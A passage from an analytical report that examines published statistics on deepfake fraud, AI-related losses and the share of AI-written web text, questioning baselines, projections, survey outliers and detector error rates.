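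Pindrop also points out that not all synthetic voices are malicious. Some people with disabilities speak through a cloned voice, and others disguise their voices for privacy. Virtual assistants now place calls for their users, sometimes to ask a company to close an account. If about 2,600 of the roughly 1.2 million non-live calls in 2024 were fraud attempts, the share was about 1 in 480. The true share is probably higher, because criminals also use machine voices to probe automated phone menus, and Pindrop may not have confirmed those calls as fraud.

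Pindrop reports a far larger share of fraud under a wider definition. It found evidence of voice manipulation in 952, or 23%, of 4,215 confirmed fraud calls at nine financial institutions. Voice manipulation includes the use of apps that change the pitch of a caller's voice in real time, which criminals have used for years. The 23% and the 0.9% appear on consecutive pages.

Pindrop's figure for social media comes from a biased sample. The company classified 40% of the content it analyzed between September and December 2024 as deepfakes, but users had uploaded that content to its detection tools, and people mostly check recordings they already have some reason to doubt.

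### What detector errors do to a rare event

Pindrop (2024) claims a 99% detection rate for its deepfake technology, with a false positive rate below 1%, but the announcement doesn't describe the test. In a statement to the US Senate, Balasubramaniyan reported an accuracy of over 99%, which fell to 90% for voices from generators new to the detector.

These are good rates for screening calls, but "less than 1%" is too vague for measuring how common synthetic voices are. Pulse flagged 0.94% of calls in 2024. If it wrongly flagged 0.94% of human callers, the correction formula from the start of the report puts the true share of synthetic voices at zero.

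The real false positive rate must be lower than that, at least for part of the year, since Pulse flagged only 0.12% of calls in the first quarter. If the rate was 0.1% all year and Pulse missed 1% of machine voices, the fourth-quarter figure for all non-live calls would fall only from 2.11% to 2.03%. The figure for synthetic voices would fall from 0.33% to 0.23%, because nearly a third of the calls flagged as synthetic would be from people. Errors this small would not explain the growth in non-live calls, but they would make the share of calls with synthetic voices quite uncertain.

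For fraud, the imbalance is much worse. A bank that takes 10 million calls a year would receive 150 deepfake frauds at a rate of 15 per million. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch about 149 of them and also flag some 10,000 honest callers, so only about 1 alarm in 68 would be a deepfake fraud. With a 1% false positive rate, the share would be about 1 in 670.

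Pindrop's count of deepfake fraud avoids most of this problem, because Pindrop looks for machine voices among calls already confirmed as fraud. In the quarter of 2024 with the lowest share, its detector flagged 0.21% of those calls, so its false positive rate on them can't have been much higher. By the fourth quarter, the share was 1.95%. Unless the detector became much more prone to false positives, most of that increase was real.

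If Pulse missed some deepfakes, the true level would be higher. Criminals can alter a recording to fool a detector, and phone lines degrade the audio. Pindrop cites a University of Waterloo study in which the accuracy of voice recognition systems ranged from 38% to 88% when attackers used tricks such as manipulating silences. The systems tested were not Pindrop's, but even if Pulse caught only 38% of the deepfakes in confirmed fraud calls, the level would rise only from 15 in a million to about 40 in a million.

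Wider use of the detector may explain more of the growth, because a count such as seven attacks a day rises when more clients turn the detector on. Balasubramaniyan told Biometric Update in July 2024 that a very high proportion of customers were adding deepfake detection. Pindrop also expanded Pulse's training data from 120 speech generators in 2023 to more than 500 in 2024. Better training alone can't explain a 14-fold rise, because the detector already caught 90% of unfamiliar voices and had little room to improve. Wider use could explain much more, but Pindrop doesn't disclose how many clients used Pulse in either year.

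### Nearly the same fraud rate as in 2017

Pindrop has published an overall phone fraud rate for over a decade. The Atlanta Fed (2014), part of the US central bank, cited a Pindrop estimate of 1 fraudulent call in 2,500. Clancy (2015), in *Pindrop Security snags $35 million to fight call-center fraud*, gave 1 in 2,900. Later rates appear in trade coverage, such as Smart Customer Service's *Call Center Fraud Is Up by 113 Percent* and ThinkAdvisor's *Tele-Crooks Prefer Banks to Insurers* (2021), and in Pindrop's own announcements, such as *Annual Report Spotlights Latest Security Threats and Trends*.

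| Year | Fraudulent calls | Per million calls | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | Smart Customer Service |
| 2016 | 1 in 937 | 1,067 | Smart Customer Service |
| 2017 | 1 in 638 | 1,567 | Pindrop |
| 2018 | 1 in 685 | 1,460 | Pindrop |
| 2019 | 1 in 770 | 1,299 | Pindrop |
| 2020 | 1 in 1,074 | 931 | ThinkAdvisor |
| 2021 | 1 in 1,199 | 834 | Pindrop |
| 2022 | 1 in 857 | 1,167 | Pindrop |
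| 2023 | 1 in 756 | 1,323 | Pindrop |
| 2024 | 1 in 599 | 1,669 | Pindrop |

The 2024 rate is only 6.5% above the 2017 rate. In between, the rate fell by nearly half and then doubled, so almost any recent year looks like a surge when compared with 2021. In its 2024 release, Pindrop reported a 60% increase in two years, measured from the 2021 low. In its 2025 report, Pindrop correctly calls the latest rate a six-year high, but the six years begin in 2019 and leave out 2017 and 2018, when the rate was higher than in 2019. Pindrop's announcement for 2018 described "skyrocketing fraud rates", although the rate fell by 7% that year.

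The 2025 report also gives two rates for 2024, 1 in 599 in the main text and 1 in 629 in the forecast section. The second is within 1.5% of the 2017 rate. Pindrop's forecast of 8% growth in 2025, to 1 in 584, is consistent only with the second rate. Growth from the first would be less than 3%.

These rates may not all measure the same thing. The 2020 figure covers calls to human agents, and ThinkAdvisor reports a rate of 1 in 40 for automated phone menus in the same year. Including the menus would make the rate much higher. Pindrop's totals have changed in meaning too. For 2018 and 2019 it put voice fraud in the US at 90 attacks a minute, and for 2024 it put fraud attempts in US contact centers at one every 46 seconds. Taken literally, these totals mean that fraud fell by almost 99% while the rate per call rose. The earlier figure is probably an estimate for the whole country and the later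 one a count of calls to Pindrop's clients.

The mix of clients also affects the overall rate. In 2024, fraud rates rose 8% at banks and 19% at insurers, and fell 15% at credit unions and 26% at brokerages. The overall rate rose 26%, more than in any of these sectors, so the increase must have come from retail or from a change in the mix of clients.

Pindrop's retail data is the least stable. Its rate for retailers was 1 in 325 in 2018, 1 in 142 in 2020, 1 in 264 in 2023 and 1 in 127 in 2024. Pindrop also reported that retail fraud had quadrupled through 2023, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 1 in 1,050. These swings seem more likely to come from a small and changing group of retail clients than from criminals losing interest in retailers and then coming back. One global retailer had tens of thousands of fraudulent refund requests a month. At 20,000 a month, it would account for over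 a third of the 686,000 attempts a year that Pindrop's 46-second figure implies.

The choice of starting year can reverse the trend. Pindrop reports that brokerage fraud rose 209% from 2020 to 2024, when it reached 1 call in 2,233. But the rate in 2018 was 1 in 1,742, so the 2024 rate was about a fifth lower than that.

### The 2026 figures

In February 2026, Pindrop reported that AI fraud had risen 1,210% in 2025 and that other fraud was up 195% at the end of the year. In the footnotes, Pindrop describes the basis only as its own data from January to December 2025. It gives no number of calls or attacks there and doesn't specify whether the comparison is with 2024 or between the beginning and end of 2025. A spokesperson told Supply Chain Dive that the data came from over 50 major US customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* (2026) repeated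 both percentages without any base.

The 195% rise is the more surprising of the two. If the number of calls stayed level, non-AI fraud would have gone from about 1 call in 600 to about 1 in 200. Pindrop had forecast a rise of 8% for all fraud. The 2026 report gives no overall fraud rate per call, so readers can't place 2025 in the table above.

Supply Chain Dive also wrote that AI fraud had "outpaced traditional fraud", which is true only of its growth rate. If AI fraud was 0.9% of all fraud in 2024 and both growth percentages are changes from that year, it would have been about 4% in 2025. If it started from the late 2024 share of 1.95%, it would have been about 8%. Either way, other fraud would have added many more calls than AI fraud did.

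Pindrop's definition of AI fraud also seems to have broadened. The company has equated it with non-live fraud, but *AI Fraud Is Surging* (2026) defines it as the use of generative AI, deepfakes "and automation" to carry out scams. The 2026 report's main healthcare example is a provider that had received over 15,000 bot calls since the summer of 2025. Pindrop's researchers found no signs of text-to-speech in these calls. They inferred from "programming-style" commands and near-human response speeds that the callers were bots.

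That one provider could account for much of the surge. A 1,210% rise from seven attacks a day would bring the total to about 33,500 a year, and 15,000 calls would be 45% of that. Pindrop doesn't say whether the 1,210% figure includes these calls.

The spokesperson's estimate of $1 billion in combined losses is also hard to reconcile with earlier figures. It averages $20 million for each of 50 customers. In 2025, Pindrop put the average business's deepfake exposure in its call center at $343,000, and a 13-fold rise would bring that to only about $4.5 million. The $1 billion may include other fraud or other channels. Exposure also differs from loss because it covers money that criminals could have taken. The report projected $44.5 billion of "fraud risk" for US contact centers in 2025, but the web summary described this as contact center fraud that "could reach" $44.5 billion.

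Pindrop's most recent figures come from a survey instead of call analysis. IT Business Net's *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026) carries the company's September release, in which 74% of security leaders reported that they had encountered or suspected a deepfake attack. A company that receives one suspicious call a year counts the same in this percentage as one that receives thousands.

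### Pindrop's case

Pindrop has some good answers to these criticisms. It publishes the low levels along with the high growth rates, and it concedes in the 2025 report that 0.33% of calls "seems small". The report also shows Pindrop's forecasting errors, listing the predicted 2024 fraud rate of 1 in 730 next to the actual 1 in 599. Pindrop correctly predicted that retail fraud would more than double in 2024, when it rose 107%. It also offers a capped warranty, with a three-year subscription, that reimburses customers for certain losses from synthetic voices its detector misses.

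Pindrop predicted that deepfake fraud would grow 162% in 2025, from 0.8% of all fraud to 2.1%. The share had already reached 1.95% in the fourth quarter of 2024, so the predicted growth would require only a slight increase from that quarter's level.

The counts may also be too low. A criminal whose cloned voice fools the agent may go undetected until the customer notices missing money, and the bank may never connect the loss to the call. Pindrop estimates that rechecking past calls against newly discovered fraud can uncover up to 22% more fraud.

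Pindrop's best argument is that deepfake fraud won't stay rare at this rate of growth. Another 14-fold rise would take it from 15 calls in a million to 210, about an eighth of the 2024 rate for all fraud. A further 14-fold rise would take it past that rate. A bank that waited for deepfakes to become common before preparing would be too late. But to know how close that point is, it would need the number of deepfake frauds per million calls in 2025, which Pindrop's 2026 report leaves out.

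## Counts of deepfakes and estimates of what they cost

Pindrop's figures on synthetic voices at least start from recorded calls. The best-known figure for all kinds of deepfakes is 8 million shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. That 8 million is almost certainly a projection, though people now quote it as a count.

### How a projection became a fact

In February 2025, the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* gave "a projected eight million" deepfakes for the year. On 5 February 2026, the government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* said that 8 million "are estimated to have been shared" in 2025. Two weeks later, its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* simply said that around eight million were shared. None of the three pages names a source. The later figures probably repeat the projection, since an actual count would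 be unlikely to match it so closely.

The Australian newspaper Shepparton News then attributed the number to "government figures", and Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, to a UK government study. A computer scientist writing in Fortune (2025) credited the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike instead, but IBTimes UK's *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Explode as AI Passes 8M Files* describes DeepStrike's 8 million as a projection too.

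The figure of 500,000 for 2023 comes from DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection. Ulmer and Tong's *Deepfaking it* (2023), a Reuters story of 30 May 2023, reported on the spread of political deepfakes. The version published in The Star as *Elections colliding with AI boom* (2023) includes DeepMedia's estimate that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes "will be shared" on social media that year. The starting point was therefore also a forecast, published with seven months of the year left. The estimate leaves out images, which the UK government's definition of deepfakes includes. DeepMedia's *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023) lists five government contracts among the company's accomplishments.

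The step from 500,000 to 8 million probably comes from an old rule of thumb. In 2020 the detection firm Sensity identified 49,081 deepfake videos online and found the number doubling nearly every six months, according to Discover. Two years contain four periods of six months:

| Time after the 2023 estimate | Doublings | Deepfakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 500,000 |
| 6 months | 1 | 1 million |
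| 12 months | 2 | 2 million |
| 18 months | 3 | 4 million |
| 24 months | 4 | 8 million |

This is an inference, because the government pages don't include the calculation, but it reproduces the number exactly. It would also explain why the number was available so early in 2025.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If $d$ is the doubling time in months, the projection for 2025 is

$$500{,}000 \times 2^{24/d}$$

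Starting from 500,000 deepfakes, two years of growth gives 3.2 million if the number doubles every nine months and 2 million if it doubles every year. DeepMedia's own growth rates give a wider range. It found three times as many video deepfakes in early 2023 as a year before, and eight times as many voice deepfakes. At those rates, 500,000 would grow to 4.5 million or 32 million in two years.

Six-month doubling also fails the one rough test available. If the count had doubled every six months from Sensity's 49,081 videos, it would have reached about 3 million by the middle of 2023. TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) reports at least 95,820 videos for 2023, which is only about one doubling in three years. The two counts may have used different methods, and both cover only the videos that someone found, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the gap, but it is large.

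Fortune also gives annual growth as "nearing 900%", an error that may have come from DeepStrike. At that rate, 500,000 would become about 50 million in two years. A 16-fold increase over two years means quadrupling each year, which is 300% annual growth.

The 8 million figure is not evidence about 2025, but that does not mean it is too high. Reality Defender considers it small compared with what the company observes, and including images could raise the total enormously.

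### What identity-check firms count

Entrust checks people's identities online for banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and other businesses, often when someone opens an account. Its figures come from data, unlike the 8 million figure. Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* (2024) covers September 2023 to August 2024. One attack every five minutes over those 366 days comes to about 105,000 attacks.

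Entrust gives the total number of checks only as "millions" a year, so outsiders can't calculate exactly what share were deepfakes. The share would be about 1% with 10 million checks and about 0.2% with 50 million. Entrust's other figures suggest an upper limit. Cryptocurrency had the highest rate of attempted fraud of any industry, at 9.5%. In the next year's report, deepfakes made up one in five biometric fraud attempts (attempts to fool the face check), which are only part of all fraud attempts. If that proportion also held in 2024, deepfakes were under 2% of checks, and probably well under.

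A rate per minute also depends on how many customers Entrust has. If it had twice as many similar clients, it would see a deepfake every two and a half minutes instead of every five, though no client would be in more danger. The count includes only the attempts on Entrust's clients that its software caught. Entrust adjusts its data for the mix of clients and industries, which should make comparisons between years fairer but means the published rate may differ from the raw count.

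Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) reports that deepfaked selfies rose 58% in 2025. Its method note includes a useful warning, missing from the earlier release, that the data "might not always mirror wider market trends".

The two releases also show how much the choice of baseline matters. In the first, digital forgeries were 57% of all document fraud in 2024, overtaking physical counterfeits for the first time. In the second, they were 35% in 2025, "up from a 29% average between 2022 and 2024", and physical counterfeits were again more common, at 47%. If Entrust used the same definitions in both, the share of digital forgeries fell by 22 points in a year, and Entrust presented the fall as a rise by comparing 2025 with a three-year average. (The 29% average is consistent with the 57% if the shares for 2022 and 2023 averaged 15%.) Entrust may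 have reclassified some documents between the two reports, in which case the headline 244% rise in the first also needs revising.

Shufti, another identity-check company, has forecast a 495% rise in deepfake identity fraud in 2026. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) gives enough detail to show where the rise comes from. Multiplying each type's share of 2025 cases by its forecast growth gives its contribution:

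| Type of deepfake | Share of 2025 cases | Forecast growth | Contribution to the 495% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-made documents | 11.9% | 3,892% | 463 points |
| Faces of people who don't exist | 42.3% | 73% | 31 points |
| Live video deepfakes and face swaps | 45.7% | about 2%, by subtraction | 1 point |

About 94% of the forecast rise comes from fake documents, the smallest category in 2025. The other categories combined would grow by about 36%. Live video deepfakes and face swaps, which most people picture when they hear "deepfake fraud", would grow by only about 2%, though rounding makes that figure uncertain by a few points either way.

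A bank reading the headline might buy better face checks, but the forecast is about documents. The forecast also depends on AI-made documents growing 40-fold in one year from a small base. If they grew tenfold instead, the total would rise by about 139%.

### Deepfakes that researchers have found

Independent researchers have mostly collected deepfakes instead of estimating how common they are. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement Around the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) examined 231 confirmed deepfakes posted on social media between May and December 2024 and found that activity spiked before key election events.

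The 231 confirmed cases can't be turned into a prevalence, because there is no total number of posts to divide by. If the number of deepfakes doubles every six months, the 8 million figure implies about 2 million in 2024, yet a team studying one of the most closely watched elections in the world worked with 231. Both figures could be right, because most deepfakes have nothing to do with elections. Discover reported in 2020 that pornography was still the dominant kind.

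Comparisons with other kinds of fake are more informative. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University examined 78 election deepfakes and gathered figures on "cheap fakes", which are misleading media made without AI, for instance by cutting a video. The News Literacy Project, a US nonprofit, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the 2024 US election, so AI's share of the two was about one in eight. In Bangladesh cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes, so AI's share was under 5%.

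These shares have a definite denominator, but it includes only fakes that fact-checkers noticed and documented, so a deepfake good enough to escape notice would be missing. The shares are also from 2024, and making a convincing fake has become much easier since then.

Few researchers try to measure the prevalence of deepfakes directly because it is difficult. If deepfakes are rare among the images on a platform, a detector will flag many more genuine images than deepfakes, as with cloned voices on a bank's phone line. Someone would have to check every flagged image by hand, and often couldn't tell by looking whether it was a deepfake.

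### What AI fraud costs

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the public. Its yearly report covered AI for the first time in April 2026, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

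A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This presumably includes complaints from people who lost money on a fake trading platform that advertised an AI stock-picker, even if the criminals never used AI. It excludes complaints from people who were phoned by a "grandson" with a cloned voice, unless they suspected the clone and mentioned it. The report gives no way to tell whether the resulting count is too high or too low.

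The breakdown by type of crime makes the $893 million look rather different from a total for deepfakes:

| Complaints that mention AI | Number | Losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
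| Employment fraud | 691 | $13 million | 3.5% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes criminals using AI in these scams to write thousands of slightly different messages and to fake celebrity endorsements. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money, accounts for about 3%. Scams that clone an executive's voice would usually fall into this category. Losses to "distress" scams, which include those that clone a grandchild's voice, were a little over $5 million.

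U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud* nevertheless treats every complaint that mentions AI as a deepfake, telling business customers that all of these complaints, and the $893 million, came from scams that used AI-made voices or video.

The FBI admits that its count is too low. It argues that because investment scams as a whole cost victims over $8 billion, many victims must not realize how much AI is involved. This conclusion is plausible but the argument is weak, because the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion would also appear if most investment scams didn't use AI. The count certainly misses some losses, since many victims never complain to the FBI.

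The consulting firm Deloitte predicts that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. This is evidently a forecast for fraud in general, though people often read it as growth in AI fraud alone. The 2023 figure is nearly equal to the total losses that victims reported to the FBI that year ($12.5 billion), with or without AI.

Deloitte explains its method in one paragraph. Its staff gave each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks a score for "generative AI fraud risk", then assigned growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The growth rates come from past trends and the judgment of Deloitte's fraud specialists, so the calculation doesn't use a count of deepfakes. The conservative scenario reaches about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update, so the choice of scenario alone can nearly double the estimate.

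The forecast has done well so far. Deloitte gives the forecast's yearly growth rate as 32%, but growth at that rate would reach only about $37 billion in 2027.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Deloitte's baseline growing 32% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $16.2 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $21.4 billion |

This is good evidence that Deloitte chose a sensible growth rate, but poor evidence that generative AI caused the growth. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 44% a year, and have grown about 29% a year since. Losses from the AI-related complaints of 2025 would explain only about 11% of the increase since 2023, even if there had been no such losses in 2023. AI's true contribution could be much bigger if some of its use went unnoticed, but showing that would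 take evidence other than these totals.

The security company Surfshark estimates losses linked to deepfakes at €860 million in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *‘Industrialized deception’ of deepfakes makes 2025 tipping point for detection market*. This is close to the FBI's $893 million but doesn't confirm it. Most of the FBI's total is investment fraud in which someone mentioned AI, so if Surfshark's figure covers only deepfakes, the two overlap only in part.

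### How one answer can dominate a loss survey

The FBI adds up complaints, but many estimates of what cybercrime costs come from surveys. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that most such estimates depend on the answers of a handful of people.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people in a country of 200 million how much they lost to deepfake fraud last year. Each answer stands for 200,000 people. 990 of them lost nothing, nine lost $500 each, and the estimate then depends on the tenth victim:

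| Tenth victim's answer | Estimated national loss | Part of the estimate due to that answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | $1.0 billion | 10% |
| $5,000 | $1.9 billion | 53% |
| $50,000 | $10.9 billion | 92% |

The difference between the last two rows could be a typing error or a true answer from a very unlucky person, and the pollster usually can't tell which. If it is an error, the other 999 answers can't cancel it, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Victims can't understate a loss by more than its full amount, but there is no limit to how much they can exaggerate it.

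In a 2006 survey on identity theft for the US Federal Trade Commission, two of about 5,000 respondents raised the estimated losses from $15.6 billion to $52 billion, according to Florêncio and Herley. Each of the two added nearly 6,000 times as much to the estimate as each of the others did on average.

A survey's margin of error doesn't account for false answers, because it covers only chance variation in who is surveyed. In a hypothetical example from Florêncio and Herley, gamblers win $23 million in a week, but a survey estimates their winnings at $48 billion, with a margin of error of 0.27%. Nearly all of the excess comes from one respondent who falsely claims to have won $1 million.

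They test for the problem by dividing the mean loss among victims by the median. A ratio above 3 suggests that a tiny fraction of respondents supplies most of the total. In the last row of the table above, the mean is $5,450 and the median is $500, so the ratio is about 11. They advise readers to ignore any survey that doesn't publish its median. Without the median, readers can't do this test.

Complaint data can be just as lopsided. Florêncio and Herley calculated a ratio of 9.7 for the identity-theft losses that IC3 recorded in 2007, and estimated that the top 1% of victims accounted for 78% of the amount lost. But the FBI doesn't extrapolate from its complaints to the whole population, so a false claim of $50,000 adds $50,000 to its total, not $10 billion.

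Yes-or-no questions are safer for a similar reason, since each respondent counts only once. Pindrop's finding that 74% of security leaders had encountered or suspected a deepfake may mislead in other ways, but no single respondent could have changed it much.

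## How much of the web is written by AI

Deepfakes are hard to count partly because nobody has a list of all images and videos to sample from. Web text is easier to count because public archives hold billions of pages. Researchers can sample those pages, run an AI-text detector on them and report the share it flags. Recent studies have reported 10%, 35%, 50% and 74%. The first three figures differ mainly because the researchers sampled different pages. The 74% figure is so high mainly because its publisher counted pages with any trace of AI.

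### Three studies and their samples

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the search-marketing agency Graphite, reports that AI accounted for 49.9% of the articles it covers from the first quarter of 2026. The study covers 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives a large part of the public web about once a month. Each article had to have at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and "article" markup, which is code that identifies the type of page to search engines. Graphite's own classifier also had to recognize the page as an article or a listicle (an article in the form of a list). To calculate the AI share, Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks.

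In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center applied almost no filters to the same archive. They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 crawls and scored them with Open Pangram, Pangram's free detector. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the share was 35%.

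In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed for 10,000 addresses that the archive had first saved that month, with no more than one from any website. They judged each page by its longest paragraph. By the first half of 2025, Pangram's commercial detector classed as much as 35% of the sample as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT.

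| | Graphite | Pew Research Center | Dolezal and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Article | Page | Longest paragraph of one page per website |
| Filters | English, dated, at least 100 words, article markup, article or listicle | English | English, paragraph of at least 100 words, short web address |
| Detector | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Open Pangram | Pangram v3 |
| Counts as AI | Most of the text is AI-made or AI-assisted (for GPTZero, a verdict of "AI" or "Mixed") | Score of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 | Verdict of AI-generated or AI-assisted |
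| Result | 50% of new articles | 10% of all pages, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT | 35% of newly archived websites |

### Which pages each filter drops

Pew's threshold is looser than Graphite's, since a page that a person wrote and AI edited can score 0.2. Yet Pew's share for all pages is only a fifth of Graphite's, so most of the gap must come from differences in the pages they studied.

Graphite's filters remove homepages, category pages, forum threads and undated pages. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* points out that people rarely use AI to write forum and category pages. The filters also exclude most of the web. According to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl have a publication date in their code, so Graphite's 50% figure probably describes no more than about a seventh of English-language pages.

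Dolezal and colleagues drop different pages. They exclude any address with more than three parts after the site's name, so a newspaper that files its stories under year, month, day and headline would lose all of them. The 100-word minimum removes pages made up of short paragraphs, which is how many news stories look. The limit of one page per website gives a tiny site as much weight as a huge one. Suppose AI fills 35 of 100 websites, each with 10 pages, while people write the other 65, each with 100 pages. Taking one page per site gives an AI share of 35%, but AI wrote only 350 of the 6,850 pages, or 5%. (Their dates may push the other way, since a page that the archive first saved in 2025 may be much older.)

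The share of AI-written articles varies by publisher. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram to classify 186,507 articles published online by 1,528 US newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, a total of 9.1%. Graphite, which also counts articles, reported about 50% for the same period. Among the newspapers, the share was 1.7% at those with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for articles in other languages, most of them Spanish.

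Pew warns that Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins. If those sites published one article for every five that Graphite could sample, and people wrote all of theirs, including them would lower Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share from 50% to about 42%.

### Two figures of 35% that measure different things

Pew Research Center describes its 35% as broadly in line with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found. The match is mostly a coincidence, because Dolezal and colleagues measured the pages that entered the archive in a given month of 2025, while Pew's figure covers all pages dated in the 44 months after ChatGPT's release, including those from early 2023, when few people were publishing AI text.

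The longer period could also explain much of the gap between Pew's 35% and Graphite's 50%. In Graphite's data, AI's share of new articles reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. If publishers published the same number of articles every month and the share rose steadily between those points, AI would have written about 39% of all articles published since ChatGPT's release.

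Pew's 10% and 35% fit together in a similar way. If AI wrote 35% of all pages newer than ChatGPT, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of older ones, then it would flag 10% of the whole crawl only if about 26% of the pages are newer than ChatGPT. If more than 26% are newer, AI must have written a smaller share of the undated new pages than of the dated ones. A smaller share seems likely, because articles and blog posts usually carry dates and many other pages don't. Pew cautions that the dated pages aren't a random subset. At most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in the July crawl have dates, and some of those are older than ChatGPT.

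The age of pages may also explain part of the difference between kinds of site. In the first half of 2026, Pew's detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. These figures include pages of every age, and universities and agencies leave old pages online for years. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) interprets the low figures as a sign that many schools and governments are choosing not to use AI on their official pages, which may also be true. The .gov figure of 0.76% comes from about five flagged pages out of 669.

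### How accurate the detectors are

Detector companies advertise near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. Independent tests largely confirm this for text written entirely by AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts from four models. In every genre, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages and missed at most 2% of those from any one model. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre. These results are close to a best case, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cutoff separately for each genre, using the same passages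 they tested it on.

Pangram and GPTZero also did best in other tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither made a mistake on 200 human texts, but their true error rate on such texts could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second. The choice of detector matters a lot, though. When the Authors Guild, a US writers' organization, tested detectors on human writing, some were right every time and others were wrong about every text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

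Detectors do much worse when someone tries to make AI text look human or uses AI to rework existing text. The research group Epoch AI had three leading models imitate a particular author after reading five samples of that author's work, then write on the same topics from a simple prompt. Pangram missed none of the 297 simple passages but 10% of the imitations. GPTZero missed 1% of the simple passages and 11% of the imitations, and Originality.ai missed almost none of the simple passages and 18% of the imitations. Scientific writing was the hardest to judge, and Pangram and GPTZero missed about a quarter of the imitations in that category.

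In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of AI models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT by reducing each one to its key points and expanding those into a new abstract. The AI-text detector Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled about a third of the rewrites "fully human-written". That share ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model.

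When AI has only lightly edited a text, it isn't clear whether a detector should label it AI. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and Jari (2025) had AI models polish 400 human-written Arabic articles and counted a verdict of "AI" as a mistake. Originality.ai's accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary articles to 12% on those that two of the models had slightly polished. But Pew wants to catch substantial editing, so it might count the same verdict as correct.

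Counting mixed verdicts as AI, as all three web studies do, also increases false positives. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of college applications, GPTZero's false positive rate rose tenfold when the researchers included mixed verdicts and accepted less confident ones. This choice doesn't affect Graphite's result much, because GPTZero labelled only 6.4% of Graphite's articles "Mixed", and leaving these out would lower the three-detector average by roughly two or three points.

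### What correcting for errors changes

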